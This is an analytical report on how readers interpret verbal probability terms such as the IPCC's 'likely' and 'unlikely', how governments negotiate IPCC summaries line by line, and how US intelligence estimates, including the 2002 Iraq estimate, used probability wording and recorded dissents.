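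In the 2019 data, 13% of the responses were missing. Wintle and colleagues assumed that some participants had meant zero and had not realised that they needed to move the slider from its starting position. Mandel and Irwin thought this plausible but impossible to check, so they left those responses as missing, and the ranking of the formats stayed the same.

Three findings suggest that the effect is not just an artefact:

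- Medians show it too, and a few careless answers hardly move a median. The 2009 median for "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the IPCC's upper limit.
- Sliders don't always produce it. Wintle and colleagues' participants put "likely" at 73% on average and "unlikely" at 29%, both further from 50% than the midpoints of the official ranges. Their readings were regressive only for the terms near the ends of the scale.
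- The wording of the range matters. Wintle and colleagues cite work by Harris and others in which people gave less regressive answers when they saw "66–100%" than when they saw ">66%". Careless use of a slider would not explain that difference.

None of these experiments measured how much of the effect comes from the method. Some of it probably does, particularly at the ends of the scale. Another part comes from the IPCC's definitions, since reading "very likely" as 85% is reasonable in ordinary English but counts as wrong.

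### Redrawing the ranges

A body could instead redefine the words to match what readers already think they mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, with data from the 2014 study, whose participants had also said what the four terms meant to them in daily use. The team used the American answers to calculate the cut-off points that would give the most agreement, then checked the new ranges against British and Australian readings of the IPCC's sentences.

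Budescu reports that about 40% of those readings fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The share roughly doubled for "very likely" and "very unlikely", whose IPCC ranges he considers much too narrow and too extreme. He recommended that the IPCC base its ranges on ordinary usage and remove the overlaps between them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers scored existing answers against a wider target, so no participant understood the words any better. A wider range also conveys less. If "very likely" covered anything from 80% up, a government could no longer tell from the phrase whether it faced an 80% or a 95% chance. Wintle and colleagues point out that bodies dealing with extreme risks may need to reserve some words for the ends of the scale. Removing the overlaps would also force authors who write "likely" to claim an upper limit on the probability.

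The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) removed the overlaps between ranges but kept the technical boundaries. Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2023) shows that "very likely" in EFSA's scale means 90–95%, even narrower than the IPCC's range and presumably harder for an unprepared reader to guess.

The argument for following ordinary usage is stronger for a new body than for the IPCC, which would have to explain why "very likely" changed meaning between its sixth and seventh reports. A panel on AI has no earlier reports to match. The US intelligence scale may show what such a panel could gain, since 59% of best estimates fell inside the official ranges even when readers saw no numbers. In a national survey of Americans that Budescu and two colleagues published in 2012, the figure was 21% for IPCC terms without guidance. The two studies had different participants and subjects,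 so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the ranges.

### "Unlikely" as a sign of disagreement

Readers who correctly understand the probability a phrase expresses may still draw the wrong conclusion from its wording. "There is a small chance of flooding" and "flooding is unlikely" can express the same probability, but the first draws attention to the possibility that it will flood and the second to the possibility that it won't. This property is called *directionality*. The IPCC's terms for low probabilities, such as "unlikely", are all negative, meaning that they draw attention to the event not happening.

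Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences in eight experiments with 4,150 people, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. They preregistered all eight, putting their plans on record before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 301 people in the UK each saw one of four phrases: "unlikely", "the likelihood is low", "a small probability" or "a small possibility". The average probability people assigned to each phrase was between 15% and 19%, with no significant difference among the phrases. Participants then chose a reason to complete a sentence about a flood. After "it is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", 91% chose a reason against flooding, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 21% after "a small possibility".

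The participants also imagined a television discussion in which a climate scientist gave a forecast of warming. When the scientist called a rise of 3°C "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the others and 15% thought the scientist agreed. For "a small possibility", the figures were 22% and 34%. In everyday conversation people often say "unlikely" to contradict someone who sounds too sure, which may be why readers infer disagreement from it.

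A second experiment showed 481 people a chart of 200 model runs that projected a sea-level rise of between 50 and 90 centimetres. Asked to complete a sentence beginning "it is unlikely that the sea level will rise", 60% chose a value that none of the runs had produced, compared with 11% when the sentence used "a small possibility". Most participants understood the chart. The 86% who answered all three questions about it correctly chose such values just as often as the rest. A reader who associates "unlikely" with outcomes outside the evidence could easily dismiss a risk that the models do support.

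Juanchich and colleagues put phrases such as "unlikely" and "a small possibility" into newspaper headlines and asked 414 people how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree. For a forecast of warming in Australia, estimates were more than one standard deviation lower with "unlikely" than with "a small possibility". For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the gap was only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

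The fifth experiment is the most useful for a body choosing its wording, because it named the IPCC as the source and included a version with numbers. Each of the 802 participants read one statement about whether global warming would reach 3°C.

| Statement attributed to the IPCC | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who thought it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C |
|---|---|---|
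| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| It is likely that warming will not reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |
| There is a small probability that warming will reach 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that warming will reach 3°C | 62 | 79% |

The numerical range did about as well as the positive phrase. It also told readers that the chance was at least 10%, whereas "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale goes down to zero. That minimum cannot fully explain the range's score, though, because "a small probability" sets no minimum and scored almost as high.

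Authors who dislike "unlikely" could instead describe the opposite outcome as "likely". A fourth experiment found that readers see more agreement behind such statements, but the second row shows that this advantage disappears when the "likely" statement itself contains a "not".

Readers' worry about climate change did not differ among the four statements. There is some evidence that directionality affects behaviour. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier study that used a computer game, in which players were less ready to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability".

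The agreement results may also depend on what the readers already believed. Someone who expects the UK to warm by more than 2.3°C, and assumes that most scientists do too, will think that few scientists would call such warming "unlikely". This is a sensible inference about scientists rather than a misreading of the word. The sixth experiment, with 873 people, fits this explanation. "Unlikely" reduced the perceived agreement about warming above 2.3°C, which readers tended to expect, but had no significant effect for warming above 4.1°C, which was more than they expected. An AI panel that called a runaway acceleration "unlikely" should therefore expect the most suspicion from readers who already expect one.

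*Words or Numbers?* (2025) also suggests that people can value a prospect differently when its probability is given in words, even if they interpret the words as intended. Its participants put a price on uncertain prospects. Some of those who saw words took "about as likely as not" to mean close to 50% and "likely" to mean close to 75%, as the researchers intended. They still set prices 14 and 23 pence lower, respectively, than people who saw the numbers. At the other three levels of probability, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

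### Policymakers

All the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. The IPCC writes mainly for governments, and an official who works with its reports every week may read them better than a volunteer who spends a few minutes on them. Patt and Schrag allowed that highly trained people might show less bias. Juanchich and colleagues call for research on whether the effects they found extend to policymakers and climate scientists.

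Some indirect evidence suggests that skill with numbers, education and training are not enough to make readers interpret probability words as officially defined. In the 2019 experiment, participants who were better with numbers agreed more closely with the official definitions, but the correlation was modest (0.25), and education level made no detectable difference. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases, varied as much as other people once the context changed. Kause and colleagues found in their survey that even experts working on IPCC reports often misread the IPCC's own terms.

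Officials may misread probability words too, but the figures for the public may overstate their mistakes. Officials can also ask advisers what a phrase means, but a public declaration is meant for voters and journalists as well, who usually have no advisers to ask.

### Language models as readers

Many people now encounter a report through an AI model's summary, so the model has to interpret the probability words first. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) found that these words had very little influence on the models of that time unless the models received special training. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human readings of some of the words but not others.

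In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number on each of 11 expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, and their answers agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and about 37% for people.

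For the other words, the models' numbers were mostly somewhat higher than people's. This differs from regressive interpretation, which would move numbers toward 50%, raising them for "unlikely" but lowering them for "likely". The gap appeared about 2 percentage points larger for negative words, but with only 19 models, Petridis and colleagues treat this as suggestive.

They also tested whether each model was consistent with itself by giving it a number, asking for a word that described the number, and then asking separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average, and most of the other large models were within about 8. Four small models were off by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time. The quality of an AI summary may therefore depend heavily on which model a reader uses.

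These tests presented the words on their own, but in a report they accompany claims. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and others in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true than when it accompanied one they treated as false. People do this too, but much less.

Translating from numbers into words seems to be harder. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated forecasts, each made up of 100 sampled probabilities, and asked them to choose one of seven terms like the IPCC's. The models generally chose the same term when they saw the same forecast again. But their choices did not reliably follow the size of the probability, so a model might use "likely" for one forecast and a weaker term for another with a higher probability. They were even worse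 at describing how uncertain the forecast was. Giving them the correct statistics did not solve the problem, which suggests that the difficulty is in choosing the words, not in the arithmetic. Most of the models were small, though the nine included GPT-5.4.

Language models also use some probability words differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the hedges in answers by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 with human ratings of 115 expressions. The models often used "possible" at considerably higher levels of confidence than a human speaker would. Someone reading an AI summary of a report may not know whether "possible" comes from the report or from the model.

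Summaries can also drop qualifications. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with human-written summaries from a medical journal. The AI summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, and newer ones may do better.

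None of these studies followed a graded sentence from a report through an AI summary to a human reader. The most likely failure is probably that the summary replaces or omits a word such as "likely", rather than that a good model misjudges the word by a few points.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is to print the numbers beside the word every time it appears. It worked in the 2009 experiment, in the international study and in the 2019 test, and Mandel and Irwin's rescoring did not change the result. A table at the front of the report helps much less, because few people consult it. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) concludes that researchers unanimously criticise the use of words alone. The range should show both ends, as in "likely (66–100%)", since people misread ">66%" more often. If the evidence supports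 a narrower range, authors should print that instead, as in Budescu and colleagues' example of "likely (80–90%)" for one finding and "likely (66–85%)" for another.

Experts sometimes resist stating probabilities as numbers because numbers look like measurements. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where analysts at first objected to writing "very unlikely (1/10)" but got used to it. The unit's head, Barnes, reported that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements behind them.

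For a low-probability outcome that readers should take seriously, "there is a small probability (10–33%) that" is better than "it is unlikely that". The evidence for this advice comes mainly from one set of experiments with British participants, but following it has no drawback. Juanchich and colleagues would still use "unlikely" for claims that readers can safely disregard, such as the idea that current climate change is natural.

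The event being judged needs a precise definition. In the 2009 study, readers gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a sea-level rise of 4 metres, and Budescu and colleagues suspect this was partly because the first event was vague. "AI progress is very likely (90–100%) accelerating" would also be vague, because the number could refer to the pace of progress, its cause or its future. A panel could avoid this by naming the measure, the period and the size of the change.

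A body that expects people to read AI summaries could also test its text on several models before publication. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) offers a method from medicine, which counts how many hedged statements in the source keep the same degree of uncertainty after a model rewrites the text. In one version, the model is told to preserve the hedges.

These experiments tested only likelihood terms. Confidence levels have no percentages to print in brackets, so an AI panel that could say only that it had "medium confidence" in its finding would have to explain in a sentence what evidence it had and what was missing.

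## How governments approve IPCC summaries line by line

Every sentence of an IPCC summary for policymakers needs the agreement of all the governments in the room, so an author can lose a carefully chosen likelihood term in negotiation. Any of the IPCC's 195 member countries may attend. *The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) recounts how the 1990 session on the first synthesis report overran by a day and ended at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at each other on the front podium. By 1993 the IPCC's rules required line-by-line approval.

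### The route to the plenary

Governments take part from the beginning, since they agree on a report's outline before anyone writes it. The rules of procedure, as the IPCC (2013) amended them, then set out four steps:

1. Experts review the first draft of the chapters, normally for eight weeks.
2. Governments and experts review the second draft, together with a draft of the summary, for at least eight weeks.
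3. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.
4. Delegates meet in a plenary session and go through the summary line by line.

The scientists who co-chair the working group are responsible for drafting the summary, usually with two authors from each chapter. At the plenary, these authors sit on a podium and answer delegates' questions. According to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, if only a few countries object to a sentence, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many object, the sentence goes to a "contact group", a formal side meeting co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence then returns to the plenary and passes if nobody asks to speak.

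If the disagreement persists, delegates can record it in a footnote or in the minutes, or they can all agree to delete the sentence. They rarely want the summary to name their country as a dissenter, so they usually ask to put the disagreement in the minutes.

The authors are responsible for keeping the summary consistent with the chapters. Under the rules, delegates should consult them about consistency, but this does not give them a veto. De Pryck writes that, in practice, a plenary that changed a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors also face strong pressure to compromise.

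Governments approve only the summary. They *accept* the chapters, which means they agree that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without having negotiated the text. The lead authors remain responsible for the content, and the report's cover must state that it was "not approved in detail". After acceptance, the authors may still have to change a chapter to match the approved summary. They must list these changes in writing, so readers can see where the negotiation altered the chapters.

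### "Unequivocal" in 2021

The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a reporting service, publishes accounts of what each country says at these sessions and, according to The Japan Times (2023), is the only news organisation allowed to observe them. Its *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) covers the approval of the physical science summary for the IPCC's sixth report. By then the authors had dealt with nearly 75,000 comments on the full report and more than 3,000 government comments on the summary. About 300 delegates met online because of the pandemic, for two weeks instead of the usual one.

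The first headline statement in the draft was that "human influence has warmed the climate system". It carried no likelihood term or confidence level, so it was already a statement of fact. Luxembourg, supported by France, the UK, Jamaica and others, wanted to say that observed warming "is unequivocally caused by human influence". Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed the change.

Luxembourg's version was stronger because it added "unequivocally" and attributed the observed warming to people, whereas the draft said only that people had warmed the climate. The authors offered a sentence that made only the first change: "it is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the climate system".

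In further talks, delegates replaced "the climate system" with "the atmosphere, ocean, and land". Saudi Arabia still objected to "unequivocally", and India said that the levels of confidence and likelihood differed among the three. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair, answered that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed with her. Saudi Arabia then accepted the sentence with a small editorial change. The published summary reads: "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land."

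The compromise was to name the three parts rather than the whole climate system. That system also includes the ice sheets, and elsewhere in the same summary the authors reported only limited evidence that people had contributed to the loss of Antarctic ice. Governments therefore approved a more emphatic word than the authors had first proposed, but for a narrower claim.

Germany raised the opposite question about another sentence, asking why the draft called it "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that the land surface would continue to warm more than the ocean surface. The authors replied that natural variability can temporarily hide the warming, particularly in the near term, and kept "virtually certain". The IPCC's guidance is vague about where the top of its likelihood scale ends and plain fact begins. The authors' answer helps to clarify this, since a known way for the statement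 to fail, even briefly, was enough to keep the qualifier.

Other disputes over single words ended in different ways:

| Draft wording | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People "overwhelmingly" caused the rise in greenhouse gases | Several delegates wanted a number | "Unequivocally" |
| Carbon dioxide is at a level "unprecedented" in at least 2 million years | Saudi Arabia called the word vague | "Higher than" at any time in that period |
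| Glacier retreat is "unprecedented" in at least 2,000 years | Saudi Arabia questioned the word | No change |
| People are "very likely the main driver" of sea-level rise since at least 1971 | India suggested "sole" driver | No change |

Belgium and Germany also wanted the sentence about sea level to say that people were the main driver "of this acceleration", but the plenary did not agree. Evidence of what causes sea level to rise does not necessarily show what makes the rise speed up.

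### Protection and delay

In several of these exchanges, the defined terms helped the authors defend their wording. When a delegate wanted a stronger or weaker word, the authors could point to the assessment behind the existing one. For instance, they refused to replace "will" with "is projected to" in statements about future warming because they reserved "projected" for results that came from models alone. Their "will" statements also drew on observations and past climates.

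Preparation helps too. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the IPCC adopted the idea of a carbon budget, describes the 2013 plenary, where China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions. The IPCC authors had heard rumours of this opposition beforehand and had made sure that each sentence in their chapter had support. The carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved.

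The same vocabulary lets a reluctant government object to almost any sentence. The book chapter *Uncertainty* (2022) identifies Saudi Arabia as the most persistent objector in 2021. Its delegates first complained about "non-calibrated language", then asked for numbers for words such as "recent" and "intensify". In one paragraph they wanted a confidence level after every sentence. The chapter argues that they used the demand for precision cynically, to slow the session and cast doubt on findings that were hard to quantify.

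*Earth Negotiations Bulletin* records the requests but not the motives, and some of the requests improved the text. Saudi Arabia asked what "main driver" meant, and the summary gained footnotes defining it as the cause of more than half of a change. Without that definition, a reader could easily confuse the share of a change that people caused with the probability that they caused it. In one intervention the *Bulletin* reports, Saudi Arabia seems to have made this mistake itself, treating "more than 50%" as a term on the likelihood scale.

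Russia asked whether a "high confidence" label applied to the increase in extreme heat or to the human role in it. It applied to the human role, while the increase itself was rated "virtually certain". A hostile or a careful delegate could have asked that question, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of obstruction. If Saudi Arabia meant to delay the summary, it had little success, since the session finished less than an hour late.

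Governments sometimes disagree about whether to use technical terms or numbers. Saint Kitts and Nevis objected to "more than a 50% likelihood" because it was not calibrated language. The authors said it meant exactly the same as "more likely than not", and that other countries had asked for the number in an earlier round because policymakers would find it clearer.

Authors keep most low-confidence findings out of the summaries, partly because they expect such challenges. In 2021, small island states argued that low confidence was no reason to omit critical information. When Saudi Arabia questioned a low-confidence statement about tropical cyclones, Masson-Delmotte defended including it, and it stayed in the summary.

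### What the authors lost in Berlin

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary on cutting emissions. Experts and governments had sent in more than 38,000 comments (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014*, 2014). The Harvard economist Robert Stavins, who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, sent the co-chairs a letter of complaint after the meeting and published it in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014).

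The authors finished their draft of the section on Monday, and the plenary reached it at about ten on Friday night. Delegates would not discuss it there, so the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to produce acceptable text. The group started at about eleven, and the plenary approved its version at about three in the morning. That version left out almost 75% of the draft, including nearly all the explanations and examples.

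Several members of the group, and perhaps most, were negotiators in the UN climate talks. They were asked to approve a critical review of research on agreements they negotiated, which Stavins called an "irreconcilable conflict of interest". In a second post, *Understanding the IPCC*, Stavins (2014) said that governments had cut passages for conflicting with national positions, without questioning their scientific validity. He blamed the procedure rather than any particular country, since nearly every delegate behaved the same way and one objection was enough to remove a sentence.

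Two of the disputes had implications for the talks that led to the Paris Agreement in 2015, De Pryck explains. One concerned a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had worked. The other concerned a graph of emissions that grouped countries by income. A graph showing that emissions were growing fastest in one group of countries could support an argument for asking more of them.

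The three co-chairs replied to Stavins in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They acknowledged that parts of the text had been cut because governments were unlikely to approve them, but noted that the authors had also agreed to the final version. They considered that version scientifically credible, "even if scientists would like to see a much broader consensus". One of the co-chairs, Ottmar Edenhofer, later called for a rethink of how the IPCC assesses policy, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*.

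The authors' agreement is weaker evidence than the co-chairs' letter suggests. "I eventually gave in," Stavins says in an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, explaining that a refusal would have brought down the whole "house of cards". Authors who threaten to refuse sometimes win. De Pryck cites an account by the philosopher John Broome, who worked on the same cycle's synthesis report. When governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, the authors threatened to resign. Delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides agreed the next day.

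Stavins and the co-chairs agree that the negotiation did not change the chapters or the technical summary. The missing material was still available there, but authors told Hughes that hardly anyone reads a whole chapter except reviewers, colleagues and students.

### Whether approval weakens the text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) is the most systematic study of the process. It found that approval made some summaries easier to read but not others. The study followed one summary through every stage of revision, and most of the changes connected with government review came before the plenary opened. Those earlier changes mainly improved clarity and rigour. Changes made in the plenary more often concerned policy relevance, the range of examples and fine points of expert judgement.

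Approval makes summaries longer. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports from the same study that every final summary was 17% to 53% longer than its original draft. Passages on observed warming grew by 67%, and those on an apparent pause in warming by 137%.

These measures cannot show whether the findings became weaker, because an added sentence may be a useful definition or a caveat that obscures the point. Chris Field, who co-authored the study and co-chaired an IPCC working group, considers the approved text entirely consistent with the science, but admits that some statements ended up like "Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements". He and Mach are insiders to the process, which gives them access but also a reason to defend it.

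In the Associated Press's *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Field also compares the process to a pair of valves, saying that scientists can move findings into or out of a summary, while governments can only move them out. The comparison fits Berlin better than the 2021 session, where the US, the UK and several other countries asked the authors to restore a reference to ocean acidification from an earlier draft, and they did. Governments can get a finding added if the chapters support it and the authors agree.

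The evidence so far suggests that a summary's subject matters more than the approval procedure. Delegates in 2021 were arguing about physical measurements, and one experienced delegate called that summary "the easiest one" of the three. In Berlin, delegates were arguing about an assessment of their governments' own agreements. Politics can still affect a broader summary. The Japan Times, drawing on *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, reported that China, the US and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that significantly altered the 2023 synthesis.

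### What governments give in return

Supporters of line-by-line approval say it makes governments co-owners of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". Mach says in *Climate summaries 'for grownups,' but not too difficult for policymakers* (2016) that agreeing on every sentence builds ownership among researchers as well as governments. A delegation that has approved a finding will struggle to call it unfounded in later climate talks. Campaigners have also used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy.

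The plenary also gives countries that had little part in the writing a say in the text. Hughes found that 60% of the authors who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth reports came from 14 countries, and over a third came from the US, Germany and the UK alone. At the 2021 session, many African and island delegates asked for more on the kinds of drought that affected their countries.

But approval does not bind a government as firmly as Pachauri implied. After the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the US had the minutes record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. Later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a motion for the UN climate conference to "welcome" the report. Ownership may not extend far beyond the delegates, either. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British legislators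 underestimated how soon global emissions have to peak, although their government had approved the summaries.

Critics say that line-by-line approval reduces the text to the weakest wording every government will accept. Unanimity gives each country a veto, and vague wording is often the easiest way to satisfy everyone. The IPCC's rules also allow a summary to record a disagreement. A footnote in the Berlin summary could have named the governments that disputed the findings on international cooperation, but delegates dislike being named, which makes deleting the disputed text more attractive.

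The process also takes years, most of which go into drafting and reviewing the reports. The approval session that follows is hard to shorten because any delegation can reopen a sentence, and delegates in 2021 often worked more than 13 hours a day.

Some researchers would keep government approval but direct more attention to the chapters and technical summaries, as Stavins also recommended. Others would move the most political questions to a separate process that governments do not control. Under either change, a short summary may still be unable to both state the authors' findings in full and win the governments' agreement.

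### Disputes since 2025

Governments have had trouble agreeing even on a timetable for the seventh report. In early 2025 they let the IPCC appoint authors and hold a first meeting, but put off the longer schedule. They returned to it in Lima that October, and the draft minutes (IPCC, 2026) list tentative delivery dates of May, June and July 2028 for the three working groups. Countries are due to complete their second joint review of progress under the Paris Agreement in 2028, and a late report could not inform it.

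Delegates in Lima also failed to approve the minutes of two earlier sessions because they could not agree on whether "many" or "most" countries had supported a position. Some suggested naming the countries on each side instead. That would be more precise but would remove the anonymity that helps delegates compromise.

A presidential memorandum of January 2026 ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC. If American delegates don't attend the approval sessions, they will have no say over the next summaries, and nobody will be able to tell a later administration that its own government approved them. The United States could probably return quickly, because the IPCC's rules define its members as countries that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization.

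The UN Environment Programme uses a similar procedure for its *Global Environment Outlook*, a broad assessment of the environment. In 2025, governments failed to agree on a summary for the seventh edition, and the programme published the full report that December without one. In Berlin, by contrast, the authors gave up most of a section to save the summary.

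## Probability terms and recorded dissent in intelligence estimates

US intelligence agencies also write joint assessments, but an agency that disagrees with a sentence can add a dissent to the text instead of blocking the sentence. Their most authoritative joint paper is the National Intelligence Estimate, a classified document on a single question, such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. The National Intelligence Council, which works for all the agencies, manages the drafting. Specialists from each agency then review the draft together, and the heads of the agencies approve it, usually in one meeting.

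### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that worked on this wording, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the rest of the board, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

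The misunderstanding therefore began before anyone read the estimate. Board members whose odds differed by up to 60 percentage points thought they agreed because they had used a vague phrase. If they had written down their own odds before the discussion, as the IPCC now suggests its authors do, they would have noticed the difference.

Vague wording caused trouble again in 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

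Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give probability terms fixed meanings. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the evidence was seldom good enough to tell eleven levels apart. They then started from the numbers instead and kept five levels.

| Kent's term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
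| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted analysts to use it without an adjective. Used this way, the word would serve roughly the same purpose as the IPCC's grades for evidence and agreement when authors cannot give a probability. Analysts needed such a term because their customers would not accept "it is impossible to estimate" and would ask what the analysts were paid for.

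He also noticed that an analyst who calls an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" will probably sound more negative than intended. Juanchich and colleagues measured much the same effect sixty years later.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought his definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also said that many readers would miss the distinctions, and Kent admitted this. The definitions were also hard to enforce, since nobody was going to tell the director of the CIA that he couldn't use a phrase he had just written. Kent gave up on printing his chart in every estimate, and according to the CIA's introduction to his essay, his efforts at quantification "did not prevail".

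Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, looked for 50 expressions in the key judgements of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", which appeared over 700 times. On its own, "will" expresses certainty, though some of these uses may have come with "probably".

### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, with Congress about to debate a war, several senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies produced it in under three weeks, although an estimate typically takes three to six months. Their specialists had only one day together to review the draft.

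The key judgements of *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) combine unqualified statements with hedged ones. A list at the end gives confidence levels for eight of the judgements.

| Subject | Wording | Confidence listed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | "Baghdad has" them | High |
| Mobile factories for biological agents | "Baghdad has" them | None |
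| A nuclear weapon within the decade | Iraq "probably will have" one | Moderate |
| At least 100 tons of chemical agents | Saddam "probably has stocked" this much | None |
| Smallpox as a weapon | "Chances are even" | None |
| When Saddam would use such weapons | No estimate | Low |

The agencies' unqualified "has" for chemical weapons is hard to reconcile with their admission further down that they had "little specific information" on the stockpile.

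The confidence list was also confusing. Its one moderate-confidence item stated both that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon and that it was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. In a defence of the estimate that ProCon reprints, an official says the agencies had moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The presidential commission that later investigated the estimate instead applied "moderate" to the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade. The high-confidence items included a statement that Iraq was continuing its nuclear programme, so a reader could find either high or moderate confidence in the nuclear threat, depending on the item.

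### Where the dissents appeared

Three offices put disagreements on record, each in a different place:

- **The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR)** did not see a "compelling case" that Iraq had an integrated programme to acquire nuclear weapons, and declined to predict when it might get one. It thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were far more likely to be for artillery rockets than for enriching uranium. The opening paragraph pointed readers to this view, which filled two paragraphs at the end of the key judgements.
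- **The Energy Department** agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. This took one sentence in brackets.
- **The Air Force's intelligence director** thought Iraq's new drone was mainly for reconnaissance, not for spraying chemical or biological agents. This was one item in a list of findings about missiles and drones.

In the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, most agencies regarded the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy as part of the "compelling evidence" for a nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) disagreed, relying on technical experts at the Energy Department who had concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to gas centrifuges. Because "most agencies" indicates only how many agreed, readers needed to know which agencies disagreed, and what they knew about centrifuges, to judge how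 much weight to give the majority view.

INR had a further objection that was much harder to find. On page 24 the agencies wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying" to buy uranium. INR's view that the claims about Africa were "highly dubious" appeared on page 84, in an annex about the aluminium tubes. *Statement From CIA Director George Tenet On Niger* acknowledges that the dissent came "much later" in the text, in a passage on another matter. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* describes the misplacement as an accident, caused partly by the speed of the drafting.

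The public had even less chance of seeing the doubts. The unclassified version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), opens with the same judgement but omits the words "We judge" and the pointer to INR's view. It also changes "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" to "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts", stating an inference as fact. An appendix published by the Australian Parliament underlines the words in the classified judgements that the public version left out.

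### What the inquiries said about the wording

The presidential commission wrote in its *Case Study* of Iraq that "these assessments were all wrong." Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. They found no stockpiles of biological agents, no mobile factories and no substantial stockpile of chemical weapons. The tubes were best explained as rocket parts.

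The commission blamed the agencies for letting their suspicion of Iraq become a presumption and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. Nearly all the information about mobile factories, for example, came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The commission did not blame the agencies for the suspicion itself, since Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had deceived inspectors.

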